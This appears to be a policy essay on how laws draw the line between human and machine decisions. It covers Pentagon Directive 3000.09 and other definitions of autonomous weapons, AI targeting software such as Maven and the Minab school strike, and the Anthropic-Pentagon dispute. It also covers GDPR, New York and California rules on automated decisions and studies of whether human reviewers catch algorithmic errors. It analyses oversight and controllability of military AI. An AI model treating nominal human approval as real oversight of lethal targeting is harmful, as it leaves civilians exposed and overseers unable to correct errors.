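The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public version, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets", meaning use force against them, with no more input from an operator. An autonomous weapon is classed as operator-supervised if the operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group.

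A semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, identify and track them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact. The operator only has to decide what to attack.

The definitions overlap because a weapon counts as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what someone intends it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose makers intend it to wait for an operator, satisfies both. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior approval for any weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. But a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one, so intent still determines whether the weapon needs approval, much as design intent determines a car's level under J3016.

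Weapons both above and below the threshold must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test them under realistic conditions, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching their functions on and off. California's rules for autonomous cars impose nothing comparable on Level 2 systems, so a weapons developer gains less than a carmaker by staying just below the threshold.

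The developer avoids the senior review, in which three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They check that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. They also check that the design accounts for the danger to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet many of the same requirements, but officials judge compliance through the ordinary procurement process.

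The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

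Missile defence explains much of this list. When dozens of missiles arrive at once, an operator who had to approve each interception might approve the last ones too late. Letting the system act without a human can therefore be safer, as with the emergency brake that Uber disabled.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is newer than the others. It does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the current text replaced in 2023. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets on their own if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text drops this rule, though it keeps a general duty to stop or ask an operator when an attack can't go as intended. The specific rule was worth having, because a commander will be most tempted to let a drone choose its own targets when its radio link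 is jammed.

The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. A landmine is perhaps the oldest weapon that attacks without an operator, and it "selects" whoever steps on it, whether a soldier or a child. An autonomous program that cut off a hospital's electricity could also kill people. The Pentagon regulates mines and cyber operations through other policies, but a general rule against machines that kill without a human decision would probably start with mines.

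The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Congress requires notice of such waivers, and it added provisions on legal reviews in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* inferred from the directive that the United States does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The directive's text does not support such a confident reading, since the three officials may approve one.

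Outsiders cannot tell how often they have done so, or how often developers keep an operator's approval in a design to avoid the review. The Pentagon will not comment on how the process applies to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Ito and Sallee could detect how Japanese carmakers responded because the weight of every model was public, but nobody has comparable data for weapons.

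### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no public reporting up to early December describes a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. A classified annex to the memorandum was due the same day, and some of the new policy may never become public.

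The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which suggests that the Pentagon might cut back the senior review. But it also requires all AI adopted by national security agencies to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement applies whoever selects the target, so it covers software that only gives advice. It is a better starting point for a safety rule than the directive's definitions, although the memorandum leaves agencies to work out how to test for it.

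The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use far more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new military command that would bring together the services' drone programmes and start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to field cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. One operator can watch a single drone closely, but probably not fifty. As the numbers grow, it will be harder to tell from the label "operator-supervised" how much control the operator has.

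### Where other definitions draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the Pentagon. Its 2021 position describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it compares what its sensors detect with a general target profile and attacks when there is a match. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. The Red Cross accepts that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons.

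Britain used to define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Under a 2017 Ministry of Defence doctrine, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". A drone that searched a valley and attacked anyone carrying a rifle would probably not have qualified, because it would have followed its instructions without understanding its commander's aim. The ministry could therefore truthfully say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, even if it bought weapons that the Pentagon would have sent for senior review. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments, and Britain no longer uses it.

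China's definition was narrower in a different way. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five basic characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task
- nobody can terminate it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of the conditions and the target
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

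The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics. Any weapon with a working stop button would therefore fall outside the definition, however it chose its targets and whatever it did before someone pressed the button. A manufacturer could add an abort command about as easily as a programmer can add a confirmation step to an AI agent. The command might also be useless in practice, for example if operators could send it only by radio and the enemy had jammed the signal. China's paper does not settle whether termination would then be "impossible".

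When China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2018, it gave up little that it was likely to want. Few armies want a weapon they cannot stop, and the law of war already forbids weapons that attack indiscriminately.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does a working stop button take it outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2023 | It can select and engage targets without further intervention | No, it becomes operator-supervised |
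| Red Cross, 2021 | It selects targets and applies force without human intervention | No |
| Britain, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent | No, but hardly any weapon qualifies |
| China, 2018 | It has five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can stop it | Yes |

The Pentagon's treatment of the stop button is the most sensible of these. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous and needs the senior review unless it is in one of the exempt groups. A stop button makes a weapon supervised only if it lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

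Many governments and campaigners would prefer to ask whether a weapon is under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what such control requires, and most of it amounts to controllability: the technology must be predictable and reliable, users must have accurate information about the weapon and where they are using it, people must be able to act in time, and someone must be accountable.

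The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", serves a similar purpose, but American diplomats deliberately left it vague. According to Just Security, they explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's setting. A ship's missile defences at sea do call for less supervision than a drone over a town, but a standard that varies with the setting is hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire, but to decide whether human judgment was "appropriate" or control was "meaningful", the inspector would need to know what the operator saw, how long they had and what else they were doing.

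### One machine in several categories

Because the American categories depend on intended use, a weapon can move from one to another without any change to its hardware. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can recognize and track targets and coordinate their attacks as a swarm. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that a person watches and can intervene. This would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous. The two configurations may differ only in a software setting and the operating procedures.

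The Altius shows how easily a developer could change a weapon's category, but not that Anduril did so to avoid a review. If operators have the time and information to judge each target, their approval makes the weapon safer, just as the pharmacists' careful checks make design A safer in the dosing example. Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep a person in charge. Autonomous weapons can react badly to unfamiliar surroundings, hackers can interfere with them, and they may attack the wrong thing.

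The people who use a weapon can also change its category. The directive forbids American commanders from using an exempt weapon in a way that would need senior review, unless they get approval first. Other forces may have no such rule. STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous, which STM disputes. Both accounts could be accurate if forces in Libya used the drone in a way STM did not intend.

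Autonomy in this sense doesn't require advanced AI. Since the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself, which arguably makes it autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But its category may depend on how its users launch it. The directive treats a homing munition as semi-autonomous if tactics make it likely that its sensor will find only the targets an operator has chosen. A Harpy that flew towards one known radar in an empty desert might meet that condition, but one that circled near a city until any radar switched on would not. In this example the legal distinction matches the difference in danger quite well, because the drone over the desert has little else to hit.

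The enemy's movements can also change a weapon's category. The directive counts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not all tanks of a particular model. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is then unclear whether the drones should hunt for them one by one, because the tanks may no longer count as a particular formation.

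At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have driven 10 kilometres in any direction, so the drones would have to search more than 300 square kilometres. If they can recognize those individual tanks, they are arguably still attacking what the commander selected. If they can only recognize the model, they may attack other tanks that nobody selected, including some whose crews want to surrender. The drones, their software and their orders have not changed since launch, but a semi-autonomous weapon may have become an autonomous one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible for an unlawful attack on one of the scattered tanks.

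A revised directive could partly address this problem by limiting how long an operator's selection lasts and how far a group may spread out before someone has to select it again. Those limits would be easy to check and would reduce the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle.

### Software that recommends targets

AI that never fires a weapon is a harder problem for these definitions. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find possible targets. People decide what to attack, and separate weapons carry out the strikes.

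Maven is outside the review threshold in Directive 3000.09 for two reasons. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and Maven is not one. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a weapon, it would count as semi-autonomous, a category that allows a weapon to identify targets and point them out as long as an operator decides which to attack. The Red Cross definition also excludes Maven, because a human intervenes between the recommendation and the use of force.

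The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this rate how carefully people checked each one. If 20 officers had shared the work in 12-hour shifts, each would have handled 50 targets, with about 14 minutes for each. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war. To judge the supervision, we would need to know how many people approved targets, what they could see and how often they rejected one.

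One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The cause is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

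Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. The public evidence therefore does not establish whether an AI system picked out the school.

If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, requiring a person's approval was not enough. A reviewer with the same old information would have seen the same apparent target, while one with recent images and time to study them might have noticed the school. An autonomy threshold does not distinguish between these two reviewers, and research on human review in other fields gives little reason to expect people to catch such errors unaided.

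Lawmakers could widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include systems that recommend targets, but the wider definition would be hard to limit, because radar displays and digital maps also influence what commanders attack. Regulating targeting directly would be more practical. An armed force could set a maximum age for the intelligence behind a strike, require a fresh check for schools and hospitals, and record what each reviewer saw. Those duties would be useful whether a person or a machine suggested the target.

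They are also becoming more urgent. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarizes documents seen by Bloomberg. The company Scale AI goes further by promoting "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such agents would fit in the Pentagon's categories, which focus on individual weapons.

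### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 was partly about the same distinction. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When the company still refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain.

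Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. His argument was about risk, yet Anthropic based its restriction on autonomy. Under the usual definitions, the restriction would still have allowed Claude to help find targets for Maven, as long as a person approved them. An unreliable model could do serious harm in that role too.

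In its June memorandum, the White House addressed a different part of the dispute. It told national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The government has a strong reason for the policy, because a supplier could otherwise shut down a system in the middle of a battle. But the policy makes AI systems more controllable for commanders while removing one check on how they use them.

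### Whether the machine's decision is wrong in itself

These criticisms treat the threshold as a safety rule, but its best defenders object on moral grounds to letting machines decide to kill. Chesterman keeps that objection separate from questions of risk. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human should have to decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for the deaths it causes. Unlike a person, a machine that matches a body to a target profile cannot hesitate, show mercy or refuse an order. On this view, killing someone with such a machine treats the victim as an object.

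Someone who accepts this argument has to accept that a ban on machine selection could lead to more wrongful strikes on civilians. Suppose that 3 in every 100 strikes wrongly hit civilians when people approve the targets, and 1 in 100 when a machine selects them (the figures are invented). The ban would then cause two more wrongful strikes in every hundred. A defender can reply that some acts are wrong whatever their results, or that a large enough difference would outweigh the objection. If the machine made more mistakes than people, which may well be true today for most uses on a crowded battlefield, the ban would instead reduce wrongful strikes.

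Critics also point out that soldiers have long killed people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't see who is in it. The usual reply is that the gunner, or an officer, still decided to attack that trench at that moment. This does differ from using a weapon that strikes whenever something matches a profile, but only in degree, because someone also decided to launch that weapon, and where.

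If the moral argument succeeds, it supports a different legal threshold from most of those in use. It has little force against a machine that shoots down missiles, because nobody is inside a missile. It applies most strongly to autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross wants governments to prohibit. The American exemptions for defensive weapons make the same distinction where they are limited to weapons that target equipment, although a tank or an aircraft usually has people in it.

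The argument also counts against nominal supervision. If an officer approves a list of names or buildings without considering them, a machine has in effect made the decision, even though the system is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions. Defenders of the moral view should therefore care how the officer decides as well as whether an officer is involved.

The alternative is to rely on the existing law of war, which applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply to a strike on a school whether a pilot, Maven or an autonomous drone selected the target. They also give an army no reason to add a meaningless approval step, since the step would not excuse the harm.

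But the law of war judges an attack by what the attacker knew and expected as well as by what happened. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, so if an attack went wrong because nobody predicted how a machine would behave, there may be no one who is criminally responsible. The states involved also do most of the investigating. Nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon still had not published its findings on Minab. Reviewing a weapon before use avoids some of these difficulties, because officials can refuse permission without proving that someone committed a crime. This is a good argument for a review like the one in Directive 3000.09, but it would apply just as well to targeting software.

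### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The UN later set the goal of a binding agreement by 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The draft text that the convention's expert group discussed in 2025 defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon and the Red Cross do. It describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human intervening in those tasks. A weapon with a stop button should still meet this definition, so the draft avoids the main weakness of China's list. The draft also calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

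The convention's review conference in Geneva could have turned this work into treaty negotiations. It began badly on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a report in *The Guardian*, says that more than 100 states wanted a new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

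The talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) explains that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. A later meeting could adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, but the same states could block that too.

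Just Security attributes the slow progress of the talks partly to disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is. That may explain some of the delay in earlier years, but the November conference broke down over whether to negotiate at all, and a better definition would not have changed Russia's answer. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to follow the treaty.

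A treaty based on the 2025 draft would also leave out much of what worries its supporters. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warned about weapons technology already in use on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Under the draft definition, a system that finds a thousand targets a day is not an autonomous weapon if a person approves each one.

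## Automated decisions and the human reviewer who exempts them

Several privacy and employment rules apply only when software decides alone or nearly alone, so a person's approval can exempt a decision about a loan or a job from them, just as it takes targeting software outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Outsiders can see more here than in weapons policy, because courts have ruled on particular reviewers, researchers have counted how many employers comply, and experiments have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

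### Three rules and their trigger words

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the National Law Review, a company may make such decisions only with the person's consent or under certain other conditions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers have long worried about the word "solely", because almost any human involvement might seem to take a decision outside the rule.

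New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's rules define "assist" narrowly, though the word sounds much broader than "solely". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

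California's rules cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. Californians will then be able to ask how a business used the technology and, in some contexts, opt out. An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, which would have included many of the scoring tools that the final rules leave out.

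### The route out

Suppose a bank's software refuses loan applications without anyone looking at them. Article 22 of the GDPR applies, so the bank needs a legal ground for the refusals and has to handle requests for human intervention. The bank then assigns staff to look at each application, gives them an "approve" button, and records who clicked it and when. It can now argue that none of its decisions is based solely on automated processing.

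This takes little staff time. If the software handles 2,000 applications a day and each click takes 20 seconds, two people can do the work in less than six hours each. Reviewing each application for 15 minutes would take 63 people working eight hours a day.

An employer in New York may qualify for the exemption without adding a human reviewer. It can keep its software and staff and take the position that its managers give more weight to interviews than to the software's score. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their deliberations. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes that employers who keep human managers predominant "can properly note that they are not covered". Lawyers writing in The National Law Review likewise tell businesses that enough human involvement will spare them California's "burdensome compliance activities".

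| Rule | What takes a decision outside it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human who has real influence on the decision | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| Local Law 144 | Giving the software's output no more weight than some other factor | In force |
| California's rules | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Compliance required from 1 January 2027 |

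The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. But member states seemed reluctant, and a draft of their first compromise text left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They were due to discuss a revised text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), on 27 May. The AI part of the package had already reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), while the privacy part lagged behind.

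If the Commission's version passed, banks would have less reason to employ nominal reviewers, because they could more easily justify a fully automated refusal. That would be an improvement, but applicants would have weaker protection.

### Courts and regulators look at what the reviewer does

The EU's data protection authorities anticipated the bank's manoeuvre in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require human oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

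The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers lost much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that there had been no personal contact with the drivers. Uber replied that employees had reviewed the software's findings. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in Fountain Court Chambers' translation.

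Under the ruling, a nominal human review does not exempt an automated decision from the rules. But the drivers had to go to court twice to establish what the reviewers did, and most people who lose an account or a loan will never find out whether anyone considered their case.

The EU's highest court (the CJEU) dealt with a different arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend. But the bank could hardly explain a score it had not calculated, so if SCHUFA was right, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the calculation.

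The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Having a loan officer therefore made no difference, because the officer nearly always followed the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

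This test is better than asking whether a human was present, because it can be checked against outcomes. If a bank's officers approve 3 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score plainly determines the result, but if they approve 300, it probably does not. The court did not say where between those figures a bank stops relying "strongly" on the score. A bank could also approve a few more applicants at random to make its officers look independent, though this would cost it more than having an officer click to confirm each score.

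The ruling could apply far beyond credit. Hamburg's data protection regulator pointed out on the day of the judgment that companies often use AI systems, much as they use credit scores, to prepare decisions that people then make (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). The ruling would cover software that ranks job applicants if recruiters nearly always followed its ranking.

California's rule, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, defines human involvement as requiring a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The bank employees who click through applications in 20 seconds each would fail the second requirement. But the definition sets no minimum review time and does not cover how often the reviewer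 disagrees with the software, so enforcement will depend on whether the CPPA examines how reviewers work or only reads their job descriptions.

### What employers did in New York

The best evidence of how organizations respond to such a rule comes from New York. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, a few months after Local Law 144 took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might.

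The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices, or about one of each for every twenty employers. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

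The study cannot show whether the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites evaded the law. Such an employer might not use the software, might never have heard of the law, might have posted its audit somewhere obscure, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its managers' involvement exempted it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from a lawful exemption. They emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. That answer is equally consistent with avoidance and honest non-use. One employer had restricted its use of the software to escape the rule, stopping for New York jobs but continuing elsewhere.

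There is more direct evidence that human involvement was the reason in some cases. Paul White, who audits employment practices, told a reporter that several clients had set aside their audits after the city adopted its narrow definition in April 2023 (Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*). "The companies' explanation was they had enough substantial human involvement", White said. Lawyers interviewed for the same article had heard similar arguments from other companies.

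White's account shows that the definition reduced the number of audits, but not that any firm hired a reviewer or changed how it chose candidates. These firms seem to have relabelled what they already did, and some of them may have been right that managers were making the decisions. Their argument is weakest for the people whom the software rejects at the start. If the software cuts several hundred applications to 30 and a manager carefully considers only those 30, nobody has looked at the rest. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted in the article, thought this would arguably make the law apply to the employer after all.

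The risk of a lawsuit also gave employers a reason to hide audits, and would have done so even if the law had no autonomy threshold. The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects each group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a low published ratio could lead to a lawsuit. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

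Later research found more audits but did not resolve the main uncertainty. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 bias audits published by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. But tracking software doesn't necessarily score applicants, so the difference between the two percentages overstates how many companies should have published an audit.

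In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached the department.

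Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The comptroller's figures therefore show how poorly the city checked companies that accepted that the law applied to them, but they don't measure how many others wrongly claimed an exemption. The city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Rejected candidates cannot know how much weight a manager gave to a score, so complaints are unlikely to expose a false claim that a human made the decision.

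The law was still in force in June 2026, when Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers not to assume that little visible enforcement meant low risk. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 has a wider trigger. It will require notice whenever software's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so employers will not be exempt just because a manager also considers other things. The Connecticut law requires disclosure but not audits, which may have made the wider trigger easier to accept.

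### Whether reviewers catch the software's errors

An exemption for human review would do little harm if reviewers reliably corrected the software. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that their presence makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

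Much of the evidence at that time came from experiments in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, only some participants saw an algorithm's risk score. Two recent accounts disagree about whether the score made people more accurate, but on either account people did not improve on the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that people were more accurate with the score, though still less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports no improvement in accuracy. Both report that the score affected black and white defendants differently.

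People may also adjust the wrong recommendations. In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites, participants could adjust an algorithm's recommendations before they became final. They were less likely to adjust the least accurate ones, and their adjustments made the final decisions worse on average. As in the dosing example, having no reviewer would have been better.

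In a 2025 hiring experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates of different races, some with advice from an AI deliberately biased by race. Those without advice chose each group at equal rates. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people advised by the biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Managers who followed an AI this closely would still formally satisfy New York's definition, as long as the employer claimed that their judgment outweighed the score.

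Other results are much less alarming. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed an AI's incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. Safety drivers make this kind of mistake, and reviewers probably do too.

The 90% and 9% figures conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments tested different situations. In the hiring experiment, the candidates were equally good, so following the AI could not lead to a worse choice. In the other experiment, people could tell from their own knowledge that the advice was wrong. Reviewers seem to resist bad advice better when they can work out the answer independently. In hiring and lending they often can't, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have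 performed.

Expertise also affects how much reviewers defer to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing realistic work, and the studies that did find it among such experts reported a much weaker effect. Thirteen studies are not many, but they suggest that research on online workers overstates how much professional reviewers defer to machines.

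Professionals often disagree with algorithms, though this doesn't always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. *Man and machine* also describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, in which a defendant's race was one of the factors that predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice.

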